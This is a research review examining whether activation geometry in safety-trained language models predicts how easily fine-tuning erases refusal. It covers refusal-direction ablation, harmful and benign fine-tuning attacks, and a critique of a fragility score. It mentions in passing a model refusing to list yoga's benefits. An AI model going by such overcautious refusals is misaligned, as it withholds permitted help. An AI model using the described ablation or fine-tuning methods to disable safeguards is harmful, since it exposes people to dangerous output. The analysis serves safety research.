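# Does the internal separation of harmful and harmless prompts predict how easily fine-tuning removes refusal?

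## What is measured, and what would count as a prediction

Refusal in a language model means declining a request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I cannot help with that". A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, so its developer trains it to follow instructions and then to refuse requests for things like malware and fraud schemes. Companies, researchers and hobbyists use the released safety-trained model as their starting model and adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning tends to remove some of the model's refusal.

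Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how much refusal two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, lost to fine-tuning. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples that answer harmful requests. Five passes over ten such examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50% for Llama-2 and from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5. Benign fine-tuning, on data with no harmful content, raised the rate less. After one pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, it went from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to higher harmfulness rates.

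A model's fragility is the amount of refusal it loses under a stated kind and amount of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model and testing the result measures this directly, but a measurement on the starting model alone would come earlier and take less work. In a safety-trained model, harmful and harmless prompts produce different internal states. How clearly those states differ, or how many dimensions refusal depends on, might predict how easily fine-tuning will remove refusal.

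### From prompts to a refusal direction

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Researchers record activations for a set of harmful prompts, which a safety-trained model should refuse, and a set of harmless prompts, which it should answer. The labels describe the prompts, so a harmful prompt is still labeled harmful if the model answers it.

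Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, worked with 128 harmful instructions from public safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They wrapped each in the model's chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and recorded activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction. By then the model has processed the whole request and has not yet written a word. At each layer and position they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

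r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The length of r is the distance between the two averages, and its direction is the line along which they differ. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such template tokens, which makes 160 of these vectors. Each is a candidate refusal direction, since two sets of prompts can differ in ways that don't affect the model's answers. Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by their effect on the model's behaviour, using 32 further prompts of each kind. They took the vector whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful prompts, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts and removing it barely changed the model's output on them. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might encode the opening words of a refusal.

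Two interventions then tested the chosen vector. Direction ablation removes an activation's component along r. With r̂ for the vector scaled to length one, the new activation is

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

and Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and every token. Activation addition instead adds r to the activations at the layer it came from. They ran both tests on 13 open-weight chat models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablation cut refusal and brought out unsafe answers, while addition made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

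Erasing just one of an activation's thousands of dimensions disabled much of refusal and left general ability mostly intact, which suggested that refusal is low-dimensional. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions, fell.

Refusal may still have more than one dimension. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof, and left open whether the direction they found represents refusal, harm or danger. They also built the ablation permanently into the weights and tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of them without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but with only 4.4% when given its default one, so something in the edited model could still produce refusals.

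Later searches found more directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to optimize vectors directly for their effect on refusal. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. They also found separate directions, where ablating one leaves the expression of the others nearly unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together removed more refusal than ablating the difference of means. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with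 one another, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any of them still increased refusal by about the same amount, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. Ablation was more selective, since models without the safety direction still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in categories unrelated to safety. For harmful requests, then, it is safer to say that a few directions control refusal than that one does, though a few is still very small compared with the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions of the Qwen models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested.

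The separation comes partly from safety training. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial language with "safe" and "unsafe" instructions, so they could vary the safety training and keep everything else fixed. They measured how much farther each prompt's activation was from the average unsafe activation than from the average safe one. After safety training, the two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers, and stronger training methods pushed the clusters further apart. They found a similar pattern when they compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

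### Putting numbers on separation

Projecting an activation onto a direction gives a single number, x · r̂, which measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Cohen's d then compares the projections of the two prompt sets:

d = (mean of harmful projections − mean of harmless projections) / pooled standard deviation

Suppose four harmful prompts have projections 4, 6, 6 and 8, and four harmless ones have 1, 3, 3 and 5. The means are 6 and 3. The squared deviations add up to 8 in each group, so each variance is 8/3 and the pooled standard deviation is √(8/3), or 1.63. The means are therefore d = 3/1.63 = 1.84 standard deviations apart.

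A linear probe is a linear classifier, often logistic regression, that learns its own direction by fitting a weight to each number in the activation. It outputs a score that is higher for prompts that look harmful. It must be tested on prompts it was not trained on, because in a 4,096-dimensional activation space a linear boundary can perfectly split almost any 1,000 prompts, however they are labelled. The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented numbers above give 16 harmful–harmless pairs, and only one (4 against 5) is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

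The two measures part company when separation is good:

| Invented case | Harmful projections | Harmless projections | Cohen's d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some overlap | 4, 6, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 1.84 | 0.94 |
| Same gap, half the spread | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3.67 | 1.00 |
| Twice the gap, half the spread | 8, 9, 9, 10 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 7.35 | 1.00 |

Once the groups stop overlapping, AUROC stays at its maximum, while d keeps growing as they move further apart. Comparing models that all separate the prompts almost perfectly therefore requires d or a similar measure. Neither measure changes when all the projections shift by the same amount, so a probe can keep a high AUROC even when its original threshold no longer works, as *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports for fine-tuned chat models.

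Both numbers also depend on where in the prompt the researcher measures them. *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a peak d of 7.32 for Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the formatted prompt, 2.89 when averaging over all tokens, and 0.24 at the first token. Position can even change what the separation represents. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a direction, taken at the instruction itself, that separates harmful from harmless requests very cleanly but has a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction. A wide gap measured there could have little bearing on whether the model refuses.

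Dimensionality needs its own measure, stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of the activation matrix divided by the largest one squared. The singular values give the amount of variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, which is close to one dominant direction, and three equal values give exactly 3. Jain and colleagues did not report stable rank, but it can be calculated from their figures. After safety training, one direction carried about 62% of the variance among unsafe prompts and 12% of the variance among safe ones. The stable rank of the centred activations is one divided by that share, so about 1.6 for the unsafe prompts and 8.3 for the safe ones. Safety training had concentrated the variation among unsafe prompts towards a single direction and had changed the safe cluster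 little.

Stable rank describes how activations vary, while ablation experiments count the directions that refusal depends on. Activations in a cluster can vary mostly along one direction that has no effect on refusal, so a low stable rank by itself is weak evidence that refusal is easy to remove.

### Two opposite predictions

One hypothesis is that wide separation protects refusal by acting as a safety margin. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's projection is above a threshold halfway between the two averages, and fine-tuning lowers every projection by 2. In the first row of the table, the threshold is 4.5, and three of the four harmful prompts fall below it after fine-tuning. In the last row, the threshold is 6, and none do. The closest published idea is probably the index that Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, which is based on the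 compactness of the safe and unsafe clusters and the distance between them. They interpret a high value as a sign of sound alignment, but that concerns the model's present condition and is little evidence of how it would respond to fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues found that, in their artificial setting, the training methods that separated the clusters more also produced models that were harder to jailbreak (trick into answering through the wording of the prompt). This gives the hypothesis some support, but only indirectly, because jailbreaking doesn't change the model's weights as fine-tuning does.

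The margin argument assumes that fine-tuning moves well-separated and poorly separated models by about the same amount. If a model with twice the gap also moves twice as far under the same training, the larger gap gives no extra protection against losing refusal.

The ablation results suggest the opposite prediction, that clean separation makes refusal easier to remove. If refusal depends on a few directions, fine-tuning has only a few things to change, and clean separation along those directions gives it a small, well-defined target. Arditi and colleagues removed most of the refusal from several models by editing the weights, without training or harmful answers. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices of low rank. These can alter only a few directions at each place where they act, but that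 would be enough if refusal depends on only a few. Lee and colleagues take this view, calling refusal "geometrically fragile" when it is associated with a low-rank pattern that interventions on selected directions can disrupt.

A small target is also hard to hit by accident, however. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so a harmless task unrelated to refusal should barely change the refusal direction. This objection does not apply to harmful fine-tuning, which targets refusal directly. For benign fine-tuning, the small-target view has to explain why training would drift towards the target. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation in terms of the model's weights, where alignment is concentrated in a few sharply curved directions. The first steps of training on a harmless task may avoid these directions,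 but the curvature of the task's own loss then bends the training path towards them, and the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. The proof does not establish whether alignment that is concentrated in a few directions in the weights is also concentrated in a few directions in the activations.

The two predictions concern different properties, separation and dimensionality, which can vary independently. For example, a model might place four kinds of harmful prompt (say fraud, weapons, malware and harassment) each 3 units from the harmless prompts, all in the same direction. Ablating the difference of means would then remove the whole gap. If each kind instead lay 3 units away in a direction perpendicular to the others, the separation would be the same, but ablating the difference of means would leave 2.6 of the 3 units in place. Doubling all the distances would double the separation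 in both cases without changing the number of directions. So a model can have high separation and low dimensionality. A finding that well-separated models are fragile, or that they are sturdy, is not evidence about dimensionality unless someone has measured that too.

### What would count as a prediction

The most direct evidence is a forecast. The researcher computes a score for each of several models before fine-tuning, fine-tunes them all in the same way, and checks whether the scores correctly ranked the models by how much refusal they lost. Lee and colleagues did this with their Geometric Fragility Score, and they describe their result as an association in a small, mixed group of models.

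A strong correlation between geometry and refusal is not necessarily a prediction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, scored 18 altered versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models by how well their activations on harmful prompts still lined up with the refusal directions of the official releases. The score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that did not succeed. It is useful for screening many altered models, but it measures the effects of alterations that have already happened. It could not have ranked the official releases by how easily they would lose refusal, because the method gives each of them the same value regardless of its behaviour.

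Before-and-after descriptions follow one model through fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026), for instance, tracks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it trains on ten harmful examples. The model's activations on harmful prompts align less and less with the original refusal directions, the directions drift from their starting points, and harmful answers become more common. This helps explain how refusal fails. But with only one starting model, there is no comparison with a model that had a different initial separation. A model with twice the separation might have lost refusal just as quickly.

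In an intervention, the researcher holds the geometry in place during fine-tuning and checks whether refusal survives. *RefusalGuard* proposes this kind of fine-tuning. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes a version that penalizes the model during harmful fine-tuning whenever its internal representation of a harmful prompt moves away from a fixed point. If refusal lasts longer than without the constraint, the geometry plays a causal part in preserving it. The natural differences between released models might still be too small, or of the wrong kind, to predict how easily fine-tuning removes refusal. For example, the constraint could help every model even if all of them were equally fragile to begin with.

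Only a forecast tests prediction directly. For the test to be informative, the fine-tuning has to be mild enough that some models keep more refusal than others. If every model ends up answering everything, there is no difference to predict. The models should also start with similar refusal rates, or the score may only reflect which ones already refused less. A score chosen after the results are known is weak evidence. The test also needs more than a few models, because with three, a score with no predictive value still ranks them correctly one time in six.

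## A fragility score computed before fine-tuning on twenty-one models

Lee and colleagues come closest to making a real forecast, because they compute their score before fine-tuning a model on harmless data. From 21 open-weight, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, they ranked 16 by score, ran ablation tests on six and fine-tuned seven. Two of those seven often answered harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so only the other five test the forecast.

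### Finding what safety training changed

A safety-trained model's activations vary for many reasons, such as the topic of the prompt, and much of this variation was already in the pretrained model. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, which may have nothing to do with safety. Contrastive PCA compares the data with a background set that contains the uninteresting variation.

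Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, demonstrated the method on 5,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones laid over photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA mostly captured variation in the grass and barely separated the two digits. They supplied other photographs of grass as the background set. Contrastive PCA found directions with high variance in the digit images and low variance in the grass images, and the zeros and ones formed two clusters.

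For a direction v of length one, the method maximizes

(variance along v in the data) − α × (variance along v in the background)

where α sets how heavily background variation counts against a direction. With α at zero, this is ordinary PCA.

Lee and colleagues use the safety-trained model's activations as the data and the pretrained model's activations on the same prompts as the background. They run the method separately at each layer, on the last token of the prompt, with α set to 100. Suppose one direction has a variance of 50 in the safety-trained model and 2 in the pretrained model, and a second has variances of 10 and 0.05. Ordinary PCA ranks the first direction higher because 50 is more than 10. Contrastive PCA ranks the second higher, because the first scores 50 − 100 × 2 = −150 and the second scores 10 − 100 × 0.05 = 5. With α this large, the method strongly favours directions in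 which the pretrained model's activations hardly vary.

The calculation does not use the labels on the prompts, so the direction it finds need not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Instruction training also changes how a model handles ordinary requests, and contrastive PCA can pick up those changes. The labels do affect the direction indirectly through α, which Lee and colleagues chose from eight values between 1 and 1,000 according to how accurately a probe told the two kinds of prompt apart. In *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) attribute the method's limited adoption to the need to tune α.

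A high α also risks overfitting. A thousand prompts can vary along at most 999 perpendicular directions, while an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. That leaves more than 3,000 directions in which the pretrained model's activations on those prompts do not vary. The penalty has no effect on these directions, however large α is, and a direction chosen among them might fit only the prompts at hand. Abid and colleagues warn that contrastive PCA provides no measure of statistical significance and that its findings need separate checks. For *Skin-Deep*, the most relevant check is whether the direction also separates new prompts.

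### The score term by term

The Geometric Fragility Score adds up one contribution from each layer. For layer ℓ of a model with L layers, the contribution is

(ℓ/L) × |d| × (1 − |cos(v, r)|)

Here d is Cohen's d between the harmful and harmless prompts along the contrastive direction v. The weight ℓ/L rises to 1 at the last layer, so later layers count more. The final term compares v with r, the difference of means at that layer. It is 1 when the two directions are perpendicular and 0 when they lie on the same line. Lee and colleagues call r the refusal direction, but they compute one at every layer without the check for an effect on behaviour that Arditi and colleagues used to choose theirs.

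Consider a model with two layers. Layer 1 has a weight of 0.5, a d of 2 and a cosine of 0.1, so it contributes 0.5 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.9. Layer 2 has a weight of 1, a d of 3 and a cosine of 0.5, and contributes 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The score is 2.4. The table shows how it responds to changes:

| Invented case | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Twice the separation at both layers | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
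| Cosine at layer 2 raised from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

A higher score means greater predicted fragility. The score rises with separation, contrary to the safety-margin hypothesis, and falls as the separation overlaps more with the refusal direction. The effect of overlap fits poorly with the small-target argument, since the target for fine-tuning would seem to be smallest when separation and refusal lie along one line.

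The two terms are also linked. If d and r come from the same prompts, then d equals the distance between the two averages times the cosine, divided by the spread along v. Suppose the distance is six times the spread. A cosine of 0.1 then gives a d of 0.6, so the layer contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 before weighting. A cosine of 0.5 gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and a cosine of 0.9 gives 5.4 × 0.1 = 0.54 again. So a low score can mean either that the contrastive direction missed most of the separation or that it captured nearly all of it.

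The score uses one contrastive direction per layer and has no term, such as stable rank, for how many directions matter. It is therefore relevant to the question of separation, but hardly to whether low-dimensional refusal is easier to remove.

### Separation and ablation before any fine-tuning

The activations come from 500 harmful prompts from three public safety test sets and 500 harmless ones from two public instruction sets, matched for token length. To rank 16 models, Lee and colleagues fed in the prompts without the chat template. This is surprising because people normally use these models with the template, and Arditi and colleagues took their refusal directions from its tokens. The choice also affects the scores a great deal. In a separate set of eight models with the template, typical scores were around 7, while no model scored above 2.4 without it.

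The separation itself is robust. Lee and colleagues fitted the contrastive direction on half of the prompts and measured d on the other half. On these held-out prompts, d was 3.23 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.97 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 2.88 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.71 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Across 14 models, d was on average only 0.07 lower on the held-out prompts than on the fitting prompts, which suggests that overfitting explains little of the separation. The smallest held-out value was 1.69, for Qwen-2.5-3B. The separation also remained after they scaled all activations to the same length, so it does not come only from harmful prompts producing larger activations.

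But every model has this property, so it cannot by itself explain why some lose refusal sooner than others. It may not even depend on refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a later study by an overlapping team, reports that harmful and harmless prompts remain separable after harmful fine-tuning has removed refusal.

The ablation tests asked whether the directions affect behaviour. In each of six models, Lee and colleagues removed one direction at a single layer, near the point of greatest separation, and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, one of the safety test sets. Arditi and colleagues had removed theirs at every layer, so smaller effects are to be expected. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused:

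| Model | No ablation | Contrastive direction | Refusal direction | First ordinary PCA direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
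| Gemma-2-9B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Lee and colleagues counted a drop in refusal as clear only if the 95% confidence interval after ablation lay wholly below the interval before it. Four of the six models had a clear drop for at least one direction, and removing a random direction changed little, so the effects depend on which direction is removed. The directions that had an effect differed between models. The contrastive direction, which is used in the score, produced a clear drop only in Mistral-7B-v0.2. In Llama, removing the fourth ordinary PCA direction raised refusal from 0.14 to 0.32.

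The low starting refusal rates are a further weakness. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 14% of these prompts, whereas *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports 92% to 96% for the same model on prompts from the same test set. A difference this large probably comes from how the two studies formatted the prompts or recognized refusals. In the Llama row, either the model was answering most harmful requests before fine-tuning, or the test missed many of its refusals.

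Gemma's refusal rate was 0.96, and no ablation brought it below 0.92. Lee and colleagues set Gemma aside because its rate was near the ceiling, but a rate that high has plenty of room to fall. The whole forecast depends on Gemma, so it matters that the ablations at the tested layer gave no clear evidence that its refusal relies on either the contrastive direction or the refusal direction.

### One match among five models

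For the fine-tuning test, Lee and colleagues trained LoRA matrices of rank eight on 5 to 200 harmless examples from Alpaca. They measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts a model answers, on 50 prompts kept out of training. They call a model initially safe if it answered at most 10% of these before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B answered 30% and Mistral-7B-v0.3 answered 84%, so neither qualified.

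The table below lists the other five in order of their scores. Tulu-3-8B-DPO is built on Llama-3.1, and DPO stands for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Peak d is the largest separation at any layer. The last five columns give harmful compliance before fine-tuning and after training on the stated number of examples.

| Model | Score | Peak d | Before | 5 | 10 | 50 to 150 | 200 |
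|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 3.93 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 3.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 3.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 2.46 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 3.38 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Gemma has the lowest score and is the only model that still refuses anything at 200 examples. Its compliance rate averaged 0.68 over three training runs, ranging from 0.48 to 0.80, so the gap from the other models is not due to one unusual run. But the score could easily have matched the outcome by chance, because a score with no predictive value would pick the right model out of five a fifth of the time.

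Gemma answered every harmful prompt after training on 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, and only some refusal returned at 200, so it is also misleading to say that it kept its refusal. It isn't clear why training on more harmless examples would bring refusal back, and Lee and colleagues ran Gemma only once at each of the smaller sizes, so the shape of the curve is uncertain. On these figures, Gemma lost its refusal over most of the range despite its low score, and someone who used the score to choose a model for fine-tuning on 100 examples would have gained nothing.

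From 10 examples on, nearly every compliance rate is 1.00, which leaves almost no variation to predict. This is a far more severe loss of refusal than Qi and colleagues found when they trained Llama-2 on all of Alpaca, though their models, training settings and grading were all different. In the milder test at 5 examples, Tulu, the model with the highest score, fails first, while the other four still refuse almost everything. That fits the score, and Lee and colleagues could have emphasized it more. They do not report a rank correlation between score and compliance at 5 examples, but it is about 0.56 when calculated from their figures. If the five compliance rates were shuffled at random, the correlation would be at least that high in one out of five orderings.

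Separation does not explain the score's success at 200 examples either. Gemma's peak d of 3.38 is the second highest of the five. A rule that treated high separation as fragile would have chosen Qwen-2.5-3B as the sturdiest model, and the safety-margin hypothesis would have chosen Tulu. The overlap term lowers Gemma's score. Averaged over layers, the cosine between its contrastive direction and its refusal direction is 0.33, compared with 0.26 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.16 for Llama and 0.10 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. In the June version, Lee and colleagues suggested, as an interpretation, that a small harmless update may be less able to erase refusal that lies near the refusal direction. The ablation results for Gemma give this interpretation little support.

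Depth also complicates the score because the formula adds up layers without dividing by their number, which gives a deeper model a higher score for the same geometry. The weights sum to 14.5 for the 28 layers of Qwen-2.5-7B and to 24.5 for the 48 layers of Qwen-2.5-14B. Dividing each score by the total weight still leaves Gemma lowest, but it moves Qwen-2.5-14B from second place to fourth and raises the rank correlation at 5 examples from 0.56 to 0.97.

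That result is weaker than it looks, because apart from Tulu each model answered at most two of the 50 harmful prompts, and the new order happens to match those small differences. The published scores also look small for sums. Gemma's 42 layers have a total weight of 21.5, so a score of 1.315 means an average contribution of only 0.06 per unit of weight, even though its separation on new prompts is 2.88. Either the contrastive direction separates the prompts poorly at most layers, or the published figures are averages. If they are averages, applying the formula as printed would place two of the Qwen models below Gemma and turn the correlation at 5 examples slightly negative. The result depends too much on the choice of scaling to support a conclusion either way.

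Llama-3.1-8B has a score of 1.597, lower than those of Qwen-2.5-14B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but its compliance rose from 0.30 to 1.00 after 5 examples, while theirs stayed at or below 0.04. Excluding Llama for its high starting rate is reasonable, but it also removes a case that counts against the score. Lee and colleagues also did not fine-tune the three of the 16 ranked models that scored lower than Gemma: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 (1.279), Yi-1.5-9B (0.962) and Mistral-Nemo-12B (0.160). Mistral-Nemo stands out most because its peak d of 3.00 is almost the same as that of Qwen-2.5-7B, whose score is ten times higher. If the score works, Mistral-Nemo should resist fine-tuning much better than Gemma, at least if it refuses reliably to begin with.

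The four models with the highest scores were all trained with direct preference optimization alone, and Tulu is the only one of them in the fine-tuning test. Its early failure might be due to that training method, or to something else about how its developers trained it, and the score might merely correlate with the same difference. Fine-tuning the other three would test this with little compute.

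### How many models a proper test needs

With five models and no ties, a rank correlation is significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test only when one ranking exactly matches or exactly reverses the other. A single swap between neighbours makes the result non-significant.

Suppose that, across all models, the true correlation between score and fragility is 0.5. A score like that would be useful, though it would account for only a quarter of the variation. The standard calculation uses Fisher's z transformation, which converts a correlation r into

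z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

With N models, z has an approximately normal distribution with variance 1/(N − 3), according to *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*. A correlation of 0.5 gives a z of 0.549. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires the estimate to be 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true value must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So

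N = ((1.96 + 0.84)/0.549)² + 3 ≈ 29

or about thirty models. The same formula with 90% power gives 38, which is the number of cases that *Relationship of clinical symptoms with biomarkers of inflammation*, a study of bowel disease in children, reports for a correlation of 0.5. That study then added about 15% to allow for tests based on ranks, and the same allowance here would mean 33 or 34 models. With only five, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 is about 12%.

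Even thirty models might not be enough, because the formula assumes independent cases. Three of the five initially safe models come from the Qwen-2.5 family and probably share much of their training data and method. Thirty models from four or five families would therefore provide less evidence than thirty independent ones. The fine-tuning must also be mild enough, which in this test means around 5 to 10 examples. Lee and colleagues tried no sizes in between.

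Lee and colleagues have narrowed their claims since the first version. In the abstract of June 2026, they wrote that the results establish the score as a "practical pre-deployment diagnostic" for flagging fragile refusal without running an attack. In the revised abstract, they say only that the initially safe model with the lowest score had the lowest harmful compliance on the largest fine-tuning set, and they recommend activation measurements as "a complement to refusal tests". In June they also took the ablations as causal evidence that the geometry underlies refusal, and they now add that the effective direction varies across models. The revised wording fits the data much better, since the forecast amounts to one correct pick from five models at one training-set size.

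### The training data as a rival explanation

A score computed from the starting model alone rates the model as equally fragile whatever data it is later fine-tuned on. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, give reasons to doubt that one rating can hold for all data. In a preliminary experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples from Alpaca and from Dolly, another public instruction set. Before fine-tuning, none of the model's answers to their harmful test prompts were harmful. Afterwards, between 41% and 69% were, depending on which examples they used. Sets of very similar examples, such as requests for lists of tips, led to more harmful answers than examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data.

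Hsiung and colleagues' main hypothesis is that refusal is less durable when the examples that taught a model to refuse are similar to the examples used to fine-tune it later. Developers seldom publish their safety data, so the researchers did the safety training themselves. They took the pretrained Llama-2 7B and trained it on 52,000 ordinary conversations, mixed with harmful prompts and Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to them.

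They varied which safety examples went into the mixture. For each later task, they recorded final-layer activations for the safety examples and the task's examples, using a model with no safety training. They then ranked the safety examples by their average cosine similarity to the task. One version of the model got the most similar examples, another the least similar, and a third a random selection. Everything else stayed the same. The two benign tasks were Alpaca and SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers:

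| Safety examples | When measured | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Before fine-tuning | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 5,000 | After Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 5,000 | After SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 1,000 | Before fine-tuning | 21.7 | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| 1,000 | After Alpaca | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 1,000 | After SAMSum | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |

The three versions start out about equally safe, and the one with the least similar safety data then loses less refusal. Hsiung and colleagues changed one factor on purpose, which makes this a stronger design than a comparison of released models. They repeated the experiment on four other pretrained models and included two tasks designed to damage safety. Without any added defence, the version with the least similar data ended up less harmful than the one with the most similar data in 35 of 36 comparisons. The random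 version did not always fall between the two, as in the 1,000-example results for Alpaca.

Similarity has a real but modest effect. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share of harmful answers by 33 to 38 percentage points in the versions with 5,000 safety examples, and similarity accounts for about 5 of those points. The 10.33-point gap in Hsiung and colleagues' abstract matches Llama-2 13B on SAMSum, where 80.33% of answers were harmful with the most similar data and 70.00% with the least. But averaged over the four tasks, the 13B versions with the most similar data started at 16.67% and those with the least similar at 10.33%, so more than half of the gap may have existed before fine-tuning.

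Hsiung and colleagues gave the pretrained Gemma-2-9B the full set of about 7,700 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Its harmful share rose from 8% to 63%, while that of Llama-2 7B, given the same safety data, rose from 3% to 32%. So Gemma's pretrained model does not seem to make refusal durable by itself. If the released Gemma does keep its refusals better under fine-tuning than its rivals, the reason is more likely Google's instruction and safety training, including the data.

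Lee and colleagues fine-tuned every model on Alpaca examples, and the similarity of those examples to each developer's safety data is unknown. Tulu may have failed first because its safety data resembled Alpaca more closely, and Gemma's may have resembled it less. This explanation and the geometric one could both be true. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar data activates the same internal pathways, so later training overwrites the weights that produce refusal. Such a difference might be visible in the activations before fine-tuning. They did not measure separation or refusal directions, but their Llama-2 7B versions would suit this test because they share a pretrained model and a starting level of refusal but differ in how long refusal lasts. If the Geometric Fragility Score measures durability, the versions whose safety data was most similar to the fine-tuning data should have the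 highest scores before fine-tuning.

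## Three safety classifiers fine-tuned on harmless data

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three safety classifiers on harmless data, and one of them went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none. They argue that this classifier was brittle because it had concentrated its safety in a few directions, a factor that Lee and colleagues left out of their score. If this explanation is right, the result supports the prediction that low-dimensional refusal is easy to remove.

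### What a guard model does

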